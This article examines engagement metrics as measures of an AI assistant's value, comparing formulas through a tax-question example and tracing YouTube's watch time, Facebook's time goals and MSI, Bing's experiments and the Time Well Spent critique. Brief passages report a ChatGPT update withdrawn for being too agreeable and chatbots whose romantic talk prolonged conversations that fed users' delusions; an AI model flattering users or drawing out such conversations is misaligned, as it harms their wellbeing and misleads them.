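# Engagement metrics as measures of an AI assistant's value, from social media to chatbots

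## What engagement metrics count and what they leave out

An engagement metric counts what people do with a product, such as how many minutes they spend in it or how many days they return to it. Companies use these metrics to judge how well a product is doing. Websites and social platforms made them standard, and the makers of AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation, later adopted many of them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its audience in weekly users, of whom there were more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews. Market researchers compare rival assistants by the time people spend on them. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, the research firm Sensor Tower found that American ChatGPT users who installed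 Claude, a competing assistant, in early 2026 spent 5% less time on ChatGPT the month after.

Engagement metrics suit a video site better than an assistant. People usually open a video site to watch something, so extra minutes can mean they got more of what they came for, while people who ask an assistant a question usually want to get an answer and leave. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

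### One tax question, two assistants

Suppose a company gives assistant A to 100 people and assistant B to another 100. On Monday, everyone uses their assistant for the first time, to ask the same question about a tax return. Assistant A answers it correctly in 2 minutes and 3 turns, where a turn is one message from the person and one reply. Assistant B takes 7 minutes and 9 turns and leaves out something the person needs, so everyone in that group comes back on Tuesday and spends another 3 minutes and 4 turns getting the rest. Nobody uses either assistant again that month. These numbers are made up, but the formulas used to calculate engagement from them are the usual ones.

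| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent (Monday and Tuesday) | total minutes of use ÷ number of users | 2 min | 10 min |
| Session length | total minutes ÷ number of sittings | 2 min | 5 min |
| Conversation-turns per session (CPS) | total turns ÷ number of sittings | 3 | 6.5 |
| Daily active users, or DAU (Tuesday) | different people who use the product at least once that day | 0 | 100 |
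| Weekly active users, or WAU (Tuesday to the next Monday) | different people who use it at least once in seven days | 0 | 100 |
| Daily-to-monthly ratio, or DAU/MAU | average DAU over 30 days ÷ different people who use it in those 30 days | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Day-N retention (N = 1) | people in a starting group who use it on the Nth day after their first ÷ everyone in the group | 0% | 100% |

Assistant B scores higher in every row. Some other choices of dates produce ties, but none puts A ahead. Both assistants have 100 daily users on the Monday, 100 weekly users in a week that runs from Monday to Sunday, and zero day-30 retention. None of the seven formulas accounts for whether the answer was right.

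### Where companies draw the lines

Each formula depends on a decision about what to count. Measuring time spent requires a rule for idle time, because a person can leave an answer on the screen and go to lunch. The US Department of Energy's *Google Analytics 4 Definitions Guide* explains that Google Analytics, Google's software for counting visits to websites and apps, replaced its old measure of time on a page with the time a user is engaged there. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment in which people worked on tasks with language models, logged idle time separately from the time between opening the task page and finishing.

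By default, a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, according to Google's *[GA4] Session*. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the same rule at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Under that rule, someone who is active from 9:00 to 9:10 and again from 9:35 to 9:40 has had one session, which spans 40 minutes but includes only 15 minutes of use. If they had come back at 9:45 instead, the software would have recorded two sessions.

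Companies also differ on who counts as a user. In its filings to investors, Meta counts people who visited at least one of its apps on a given day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as someone who sent a message in the previous seven days. People can open an app without sending a message, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

Google calls the daily-to-monthly ratio a measure of "user stickiness". Multiplying it by 30 gives the average number of days a user was active that month, which is one for assistant A and two for assistant B. One of Google's example charts shows 72,000 users over 30 days and 3,500 on the latest day, a ratio of 4.9%, or about a day and a half a month if that day was typical.

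The number of active users can also stay level while the users themselves change. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, a 2010 paper by Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu at Google, points out that a product could lose all its users each week and still report a growing weekly count if enough new people arrived. When the stock market collapsed in September 2008, Google Finance's weekly users surged, and its team could not tell from the total whether these were newcomers or existing users checking their investments in a panic. To measure how habitually people used Gmail, its team calculated the share of active users who visited on five or more days of the week.

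Retention accounts for turnover by following one group of people from their first day. In a guide to judging young social apps, the venture capital firm a16z looks at retention on days 1, 7 and 30, and insists on counting only people who used the app on that exact day. Under a looser definition, which counts anyone who came back at any time up to day 7, a day-7 score of 50% could mean that half the group returned on day 1 and nobody did afterwards.

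Conversation-turns per session is the only measure in the table specific to chatbots. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call it mean conversation length in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* and compute it as the average number of user messages per session. Their employer, Chai Research, runs an app for chatting with invented characters. A long conversation is the aim there, but it is a drawback when someone has a tax question.

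### Tests, rankings and proxies

These numbers matter because companies use them to make decisions, most directly in A/B tests. The company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product, keeps them on that version, and compares the averages. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance, so a difference too large for chance must come from the product. The tax example is a small A/B test. The company must choose the standard for picking a winner, which Kohavi and colleagues call the overall evaluation criterion, because the test doesn't provide one. If the company uses any row of the table as its criterion, it will release assistant B.

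Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first search had failed, and they clicked on advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. Bing's management used both measures to track progress. *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* instead treats quicker success as the better sign: if people in one group pick a result more quickly, that group probably has the better system, all other things being equal.

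A ranking system, the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees and in what order, applies the metric to every view. It usually works by predicting what the person will do. If it predicts a 10% chance that someone will like a post and a 2% chance that they will comment, and the company treats a comment as worth ten likes, the post scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.30 and goes above everything with a lower score. Nobody at the company has to prefer that post, because its position follows from earlier choices about what to predict and how to weight each prediction.

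In both cases the count is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure. A proxy works as long as the two move together, but it can mislead when something else can change the proxy alone. Rodden and colleagues give the example of page views, which rise when a feature is popular and also when a confusing design makes people click around looking for the way out. Message counts for an assistant are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. They may have found more uses for ChatGPT, or each use may have taken more messages. OpenAI also reports that the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried doubled, which favours the first explanation, though that figure is a running total and cannot fall.

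A metric that rewards brevity would also mislead. If an assistant C gave a useless reply and the person gave up within a minute, C would beat A. Kohavi and colleagues noted this problem in search, where fewer queries per session can mean a quick answer or an abandoned attempt. They therefore wanted to minimise queries per session only where the person had completed the task. For Bing they preferred to measure sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come back more, but even that would favour assistant B, whose users had two sessions to A's one. They added that if they could identify tasks well, they would count tasks per user instead. On that count A and B tie at one each, so B's failure no longer raises its score.

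### What "value" could mean

Counting tasks assumes that a finished task is what the user gets out of an assistant. That is one reasonable meaning of value, and OpenAI relied on it in a 2025 statement that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time or clicks. Another is reflective preference, which is what a person would choose after thinking it over, or endorse afterwards, rather than what they do on impulse. Value could also mean that the person is better off later, for example because they paid the right tax and avoided a penalty.

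These can conflict, as small changes to the tax example show. Suppose the person had hoped to learn how the rule works. Assistant A finishes the task and saves them a penalty, but on reflection they would rather have had the explanation. Or suppose they ask for help claiming a deduction that the law does not allow, and the assistant helps. They get what they came for and may be satisfied with the exchange until an audit two years later. B's slow back-and-forth may even leave some people able to file alone next year, in which case B did them more lasting good than A, despite failing on Monday. The minutes and turns in the table are the same in all of these cases.

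Liking an answer at first is also different from finding it useful over time. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable, and later said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

Each meaning requires its own evidence. Rodden and colleagues separated engagement from task success and happiness (their word for what people say about a product, including satisfaction), and warned that server logs often do not show which task a person was attempting. None of their five categories covers how the person fares later. A company would have to follow people for months after the conversation to learn that.

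### The case for counting use

Engagement metrics do have advantages. The most obvious is low cost, since the figures in the table all come from logs that a company keeps anyway. Irvine and colleagues rejected human ratings of their chatbots as subjective, expensive and hard to scale. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with people from seven major platforms, argues that companies could do much more with evidence other than counts of use. But it also lists the quantity and quality of such data among the barriers.

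Engagement metrics are also quick to collect, though some take longer than others. Chai could usually compare two chatbots on conversation length after twelve hours. Measuring day-30 retention took thirty days and at least 10,000 new users in each group, and Chai had to keep each user on the same chatbot throughout.

Behavioural metrics also avoid some of the faults of surveys. A person can rate an assistant highly out of politeness, or because somebody told them it was good; *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that people's evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Politeness doesn't explain why someone spends 7 minutes on a tax question, but the company can increase that time by changing the product. a16z calls retention the hardest metric to game, but in the same guide it describes apps that raise early retention with heavy notifications,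 an effect that tends to wear off after the first few weeks.

The most serious argument is that people tend to leave products that are useless to them. Kohavi and colleagues expected Bing's bug to raise revenue only temporarily, because customers would come to prefer a competitor. By the same logic, B's users should drift away once they have tried something like A, and a count taken a year later might show this. But users need to have an alternative and be able to see the fault. They can easily notice that an answer is incomplete, but will have trouble noticing a wrong answer before an audit exposes it.

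Some evidence from assistants supports the argument. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *SkillChain*) tested a new version of a shopping assistant that answers questions about photographs. In a one-week A/B test, people spent an average of 2.85 seconds longer on its responses, and the share who returned within seven days rose by 1.61 percentage points. Another measure that improved counts people who ask a follow-up question or click on a product, and B's users asked plenty of follow-up questions. But in a blind comparison on 300 queries, human judges also preferred the new version to one running on hand-written instructions. Both results favor the new version, but they used different baselines, so neither exactly confirms the other.

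Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024 and found that those active on more days also completed more of their tasks. A language model classified tasks as completed or not, but it had trouble distinguishing completed tasks from clearly stated ones, and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of a sample. It is also doubtful that frequent use caused the higher completion rates, because frequent users differed from the rest from early on and individuals' rates rose by at most 2% over time. Days of use may therefore be useful for identifying people who already get a lot from an assistant, but they don't show that anyone would benefit from being drawn back more often.

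People also stay in conversations that do them no good. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of users whose exchanges with chatbots had fed delusions. Some of these users traded tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran on average more than twice as long.

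## Platforms make time and return visits their targets, and critics object, 2012 to 2017

In 2011 YouTube's view count was climbing fast, but its engineers began to suspect that some of the growth came from viewers failing to find what they wanted. The search and recommendations team had been using machine learning to maximise clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Cristos Goodrow, who took over the team that year, found that people were hopping from video to video and finishing few of them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch landing and get a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would give up and try another video, which might be just as bad. YouTube counted a view each time, so these failed attempts raised the view count.

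### YouTube switches from views to minutes

YouTube's remedy was to measure the minutes people spent watching, or watch time. On 15 March 2012 it made this the deciding factor in which videos it suggested. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow recalled alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer. Some video makers phoned to say that something on YouTube must be broken. One of them had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and was now worried about paying his mortgage.

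Business Insider, citing the trade magazine Adweek, adds that average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. Much else at YouTube could have changed in that year, so the switch may not explain the whole rise. The drop in views is better evidence of the switch's effect because it came in a single day.

YouTube explained the change to video makers that August in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that YouTube later made the same change to search results, and YouTube described the outcome of its search trials as "less clicking, more watching". The August post also set out an ambition that had little to do with misleading thumbnails, which was to matter as much as television. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television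 a day. YouTube would therefore favour videos that led to more viewing afterwards as well as videos that people watched through. More viewing brought in more advertising money, and the company also took it as a sign that people were happier with what they had found.

That reasoning covers two inferences, and the second is weaker. The first is that people who leave a video after five seconds were probably misled by its title or thumbnail, which a count of minutes catches and a count of views does not. The second is that someone who stays for three hours got more out of the evening than someone who stayed for one. Watch time fixed the problem YouTube had found because misleading titles and thumbnails lead to short viewing. But it does not distinguish a video that holds people's attention and leaves them feeling they wasted their time from one they are glad to have seen.

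Video makers adapted to the new count almost immediately. Some shortened their videos, hoping more viewers would reach the end, while others stretched them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they had misunderstood, since it was looking at how much a video added to the whole sitting. In late 2012, YouTube adopted a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as Goodrow describes in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). It met the goal on time, which required more than sevenfold growth in four years from the August figure of 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day.

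### How the recommender learned to predict minutes

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube had to estimate it before anyone pressed play. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described how its system did this. One neural network narrowed YouTube's millions of videos to a few hundred candidates for each person. Another scored each candidate, and the page showed the highest-scoring videos first.

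Watch time is awkward to predict directly, because most of the videos on a page get no viewing at all and a few get hours. The engineers started from a standard method for predicting clicks, called logistic regression, and changed how much each example counted. It works like this:

1. The training examples are impressions, meaning occasions when YouTube showed someone a video. The person either clicked on it or didn't.
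2. The model gives each impression a number *x*, which stands for a click probability *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The odds of a click, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), then equal e^x.
3. In ordinary training every impression counts once. Here an impression without a click still counts once, but an impression with a click counts in proportion to *T*, the time the person then spent watching. Training minimises the sum of −*T* log *p* over the clicked impressions and −log(1 − *p*) over the rest.
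4. Take *N* similar impressions, of which *k* led to clicks. The sum is smallest when the odds equal the total watch time divided by the number of impressions without a click, or Σ*T* ÷ (*N* − *k*).
5. The average watch time per impression is Σ*T* ÷ *N*. When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is nearly the same as *N*, so the odds come out close to that average.
6. When someone opens YouTube, the system calculates e^x for each candidate and reads it as expected watch time.

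Suppose YouTube shows two videos about the fight 1,000 times each. The numbers here are invented.

| | Man talking, punch in thumbnail | Actual footage |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 120 |
| Click rate | 10% | 2% |
| Learned odds, Σ*T* ÷ (*N* − *k*) | 50 ÷ 900 = 0.056 | 120 ÷ 980 = 0.122 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.050 | 0.120 |

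A system that ranks by clicks favors the man in his living room over the footage by five to one, while the weighted model favors the footage by about two to one. The weighted model's scores are slightly too high, and the error grows with the click rate. If half of all impressions led to clicks, the score would be double the true average, but the error matters little on a page where people ignore most of what they see.

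Covington and Adams tested the model on pages where someone had watched one video and ignored another. If the model scored the ignored video higher, they counted the time spent on the watched one as mispredicted. The simplest version mispredicted 41.6% of watch time, and the largest network mispredicted 34.6%. When they trained the largest network without weighting clicks by viewing time, its error rose by 4.1%.

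The weighting therefore worked as the engineers intended. But the test also measured minutes watched, so a model could improve its score by better predicting what keeps a tired person watching past midnight. YouTube conceded something close to this in a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Its author, who had worked on recommendations for more than a decade, wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

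### Facebook's goals for time spent

YouTube announced its switch publicly, but Facebook's targets from the same years are known largely because lawyers obtained its internal messages and showed them to juries in 2026. The company, since renamed Meta, also owns Instagram. At a trial in Los Angeles that February, Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley, questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health.

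Lanier showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising users' time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 with double-digit goals, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. In April 2016 Facebook told investors that people spent an average of more than 50 minutes a day across Facebook, Instagram and its Messenger app. A 12% increase on 50 minutes would add six minutes a day per person, or about 36 hours a year.

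Some of the goals concerned children and teenagers. A 2016 email gave "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. State prosecutors produced the email in a later trial in Oakland, along with an internal study of long-term retention, which they summarised as finding that the younger a child was when they joined, the better. In Los Angeles, Lanier went through documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg answered that he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

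Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Grilled On Usage Goals and Underage Users At California Trial* quotes Zuckerberg's testimony that Meta used to give its teams targets for time spent, but stopped because he did not think it was the best way to run things. Fortune (2026) reported that he had made a similar concession about teenagers' time in a deposition for a separate New Mexico case, where he said the company moved to other metrics in 2017. Lanier contrasted this with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that Instagram's employees had no goals for increasing time. Education Week (2026) reported that the documents seemed to contradict that statement.

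People still dispute how completely Meta gave up the practice. Another exhibit put daily use of Instagram at 40 minutes in 2023 and 46 minutes by 2026. International Business Times UK called these figures targets, while Zuckerberg described them as milestones. They would be targets if Meta judged anyone's work by them, which can't be determined from the figures alone. When Tennessee took Meta to trial that summer, Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, testified that its algorithm "is not tuned to maximize time spent". According to MLex (2026), part of the explanation was that such tuning would make advertising less lucrative. That is a reason to believe Meta no longer maximises minutes, but it is little help in judging whether the replacement is better for users.

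Zuckerberg also defended the old goals on their merits, arguing that people will want to use Instagram more because it is valuable. YouTube had reasoned similarly in 2012. Even if useful products do attract more use, a company that tries to increase use won't necessarily make its product more useful, because it could send more notifications instead.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed appeals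 in July.

The verdict relates only indirectly to time-spent goals. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The emails helped them argue that the companies wanted people to spend more time on their platforms. The jury did not have to decide whether a 12% goal had made Facebook worse for its average user, and one woman's case could not have established that.

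Later cases have not settled the point either. Meta ended the Oakland trial in August by settling. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* put the deal at $17.1 billion with 29 states, while *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) described it as covering 47. In October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). In November, a California appeals court sided with the platforms and declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims from four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*), but its ruling did not affect Kaley's verdict.

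### Search engines, where heavy use can mean failure

While YouTube was learning to maximise watch time, people who ran search engines had reason to distrust their own rising numbers. The Bing bug had worsened search results but raised queries and revenue. This was awkward for Microsoft because its executives' long-term goals were a larger share of all internet searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues pointed out that if short-term tests were a reliable guide to meeting such goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

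They found a way out by splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users, because the company decides how many people see each version. That leaves two parts that a change to the product can move:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

If an ordinary user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, the total is 20 queries. If a bug spoils the results and the user needs 2.2 queries per session to find anything, the total rises to 22. That is the 10% rise Bing saw, and it comes entirely from extra queries within each session. If the user then gets fed up and comes back only 8 times a month, the total drops to 17.6. The total rises at first even though the results are worse, because it combines the number of queries per task, which a good search engine reduces,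 with the number of visits, which a good search engine increases.

Microsoft preferred sessions per user because a person who gets bad results may have to search again immediately, but can more freely choose where to search the next day. Kohavi and colleagues accepted revenue as a test measure only alongside measures like this one. Greg Linden (2012), a former Amazon employee, recalled in a blog post responding to their paper that revenue had misled Amazon too. Pop-up advertisements kept winning Amazon's A/B tests and stayed up for months before staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and, as a result, revenue.

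Sessions per user has a practical drawback, though. Running an experiment longer usually narrows the range of uncertainty around a result, but for several of Bing's key metrics, including sessions per user, the range hardly narrowed. Longer tests therefore did little to make small effects easier to detect. The team also had to assume that a better experience would eventually bring in more users, since an A/B test can't measure that.

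Clicks had a similar problem. Search companies had long counted a search as a failure if the user neither clicked a result nor entered another query. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that this was often wrong. They used the term "good abandonment" for searches where the results page itself met the user's need. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate at the top of the page has no reason to click.

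To estimate how common it was, the three Google researchers took 3,600 queries abandoned on phones and computers in the United States, Japan and China during a week in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. They read each one and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A request for a weather forecast could qualify, but a search for free ringtones could not, because the person wanted the download itself. Including those rated "maybe", 54.8% of abandoned queries on American phones qualified, compared with 31.8% on American computers and 19% on computers in Japan, the lowest figure.

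These figures are upper limits on how often people left satisfied. When the researchers checked what Google had shown, they judged that it had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of those from computers. They acknowledged that they were guessing people's intentions from a few typed words. Even so, a company that treated every abandoned query as a failure would have marked down many of its best answers.

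A searcher who is satisfied without clicking a result looks the same in the logs as one who has given up, because neither leaves a click. Seven years later, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, still described telling them apart as a hard problem. The same problem arises with nearly every question to an assistant that answers in full, because people seldom need to click a link.

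### Time Well Spent

Microsoft trusted return visits because it assumed that people came back by choice, but Tristan Harris thought they often did not. Harris had studied persuasive technology at Stanford and joined Google in 2011, when it bought his start-up. In February 2013 he made a presentation of more than 140 slides, *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*, and sent it to ten colleagues. More than 5,000 Google employees eventually saw it, according to *The Binge Breaker*, Bianca Bosker's 2016 profile of him in The Atlantic.

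Harris argued in the slides that a few designers at Google, Apple and Facebook were shaping how millions of people spent their attention and had a duty to do it well. He listed weaknesses that products could exploit, such as people's tendency to underestimate how long a quick look at the phone will take and to keep checking for rewards that arrive unpredictably. Google made him a design ethicist, but Bosker reports that he struggled to change its products. He left at the end of 2015 to work on Time Well Spent, a movement he had started with James Williams, who had also worked at Google, and the designer Joe Edelman.

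His best-known statement of the case is a May 2016 essay, *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds*. It describes ten techniques, and several of them would raise the metrics that platforms were using:

- Pulling down to refresh a feed works like a slot machine. Sometimes there is something new and sometimes there isn't, so people keep checking, and each check can add to the count of visits.
- Endless feeds and autoplay remove the natural moments for stopping, which raises time spent.
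- Notifications that interrupt people get quicker replies than messages that wait, so companies have a reason to interrupt.
- An app can put what the person wants behind what the company wants. Someone who opens Facebook to look up tonight's event has to go through the News Feed first.

Harris wrote that the companies competed for time spent, so one that gave people back some of their time would lose ground to rivals that didn't. He did not accuse them of malice. If he was right about the competition, the choice of metric does more damage than any single feature, because a team that removes autoplay but still has a time-spent goal will soon look for something to replace it.

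The movement therefore proposed design changes, such as letting people go straight to the event or telling them before they tap how long they are likely to stay. It also proposed rules, including a code of conduct for designers, a label for products that respect people's time and a digital bill of rights.

The most developed proposal for a new metric came from Couchsurfing, a website where travellers find strangers willing to host them for free. Edelman had worked there, and Harris described its method in a talk in Brussels in 2014. The company estimated how many hours a guest and host had spent together and asked both how good the experience had been. It then subtracted the time they had spent on the website. If two people enjoyed 20 hours together after 3 hours of searching and messaging, the site had produced 17 good hours. A time-spent metric would have counted only the 3 hours on the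 site. Someone who wants help with a tax return would also count time on a site as a drawback.

Few products could copy the formula unchanged. Couchsurfing arranged stays that happened offline at a known time, and it could ask the people involved about them afterwards, but using a news feed doesn't lead to a comparable event. Politeness could also have inflated the ratings, since guests might not like to give a low rating to someone who had put them up. And the formula counts every good hour as the website's doing, including hours the traveller would have enjoyed just as much in a hostel.

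The movement took its evidence that people regretted their time from Moment, an app that records how long its users spend on their phones. Moment asked about 200,000 iPhone users whether they were happy with the time they spent in each app. On Time Well Spent's published list, 64% of those who rated Facebook were unhappy with their time there. The unhappy group used Facebook for just under an hour a day, and the happy group for a little over twenty minutes. A far larger share of users were happy with their time in meditation apps and calendars.

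This was more than the platforms had published on the subject, and it hints that average minutes can mislead because the people who spend the most time on an app may be the ones who like it least. But most people install an app like Moment because they already worry about their phone use, so the 64% probably overstates regret among Facebook users in general. The survey also can't show whether long sessions made people unhappy or unhappy people had longer sessions. Experiments that paid people to quit Facebook later tested this directly.

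The essay's other evidence was weaker. Harris wrote that the average person checks their phone 150 times a day, a number that had spread through a popular 2013 slide presentation by the investor Mary Meeker, who took it from a consultant's almanac. To support his argument about endless feeds, he relied on an experiment by Brian Wansink of Cornell University, in which people ate 73% more soup from bowls that secretly refilled. Cornell found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with a much larger group and found an effect about half as large, so the effect seems real, but it was shown for soup rather than feeds. The comparison with slot machines also relied on research in casinos, where people lose money.

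In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (2017), Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein analysed a survey of about 120,000 English 15-year-olds. Moderate screen use was associated with higher well-being than none, and only heavy use was associated with lower well-being. The differences were small, and the survey could not establish causes. The results don't fit critics' talk of hijacked minds very well, but they also don't support the idea that each additional hour is a benefit.

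Others objected that the movement was paternalistic. On this view, adults can look after themselves, and a designer who decides that they spent their evening badly is substituting his own taste for theirs. Nir Eyal, whose 2014 book *Hooked* taught companies how to build habit-forming products, compared technology firms to bakers, whom nobody should blame for making something delicious. Paul Lewis reported the remark in the Guardian in 2017, and also reported that Eyal had fitted a timer at home that cut off his internet every day.

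The objection has some force against labels and codes of conduct, since somebody has to write them. It has less force against asking people what they think of how they spent their time, as Moment and Couchsurfing did. Harris also disputed that self-control was a fair answer, telling Bosker that a thousand people on the other side of the screen had the job of wearing it down. Designers can't avoid influencing people. A video site, for example, must either start the next video or wait, and most viewers will get whichever it chooses. The company's basis for choosing therefore matters, and a company that chooses by watch time is also judging how people should spend their evening.

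By the end of 2017, the "time well spent" movement had changed the platforms' vocabulary more than their metrics. YouTube later listed "time well spent" among the things it measured, along with likes, dislikes and surveys. Facebook adopted the phrase in January 2018 when it announced a new goal for its News Feed.

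## Facebook replaces time with meaningful social interactions, 2018 to 2021

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), he expected people to spend less time on Facebook in the short term, but thought the change would be better for users and the business in the long term. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, Facebook's main stream of posts, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing interactions. The Time Well Spent critics had been making much the same complaint.

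Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained how Facebook's feed would change. Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. Now it would also predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends, such as a request for travel tips, and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would take space from Pages, the public accounts of publishers, businesses and political parties. Pages whose posts drew few comments were likely to lose the most space.

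Mosseri also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so Facebook knew from the start that comments could be manufactured. Yet he recommended live video to Pages, saying it got six times as many interactions as ordinary video. That figure doesn't measure how meaningful people found the interactions.

### The research on passive use

A month earlier, in *Hard Questions*, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had summarised the science behind the change. They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, University of Michigan students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who spent the time posting or talking to friends. Burke and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported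 improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially when the exchanges were with close friends.

This is decent evidence that talking to close friends benefits people, but weaker evidence for using a general count of interactions. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the benefit depended on one-to-one contact, and broadcasting status updates wasn't enough. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study from UC San Diego and Yale in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. That study could not establish the cause, but likes would earn points under the new measure. None of the research they described tested whether people benefit from arguing with strangers in the comments on a news story.

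### A fall in comments, likes and reshares

Facebook also made the change because activity was declining and it worried that people would eventually leave, though it did not advertise this reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal memos, reported that comments, likes and reshares had all declined through 2017. Ordinary people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline.

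A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams had never really worked out why the numbers fell, though they suspected video and other professional content. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) noted the irony that many news outlets had turned to video because Facebook insisted it would raise engagement.

The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But a company can tell whether it has stopped a fall in comments by counting them, while to tell whether it has improved people's well-being, it has to find out whether they feel better. Facebook surveyed users while designing its measure, but the measure itself was a count.

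### Weights chosen in little over a month

The company called this count meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by the CNN reporter Metz, describes an internal note from December 2017. According to the note, the News Feed team had adopted the goal in November and then had "a little over one month" to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment. The note was among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American regulators and Congress.

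The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the form of the interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The team also used results from experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. That would help with Facebook's shortage of original posts, but it doesn't measure how much the feedback meant to people.

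Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society objected that the surveys described in the note did not ask about the content of posts or comments. Facebook answered that it had drawn on a significant amount of research and had tested three versions on some of its users before the launch.

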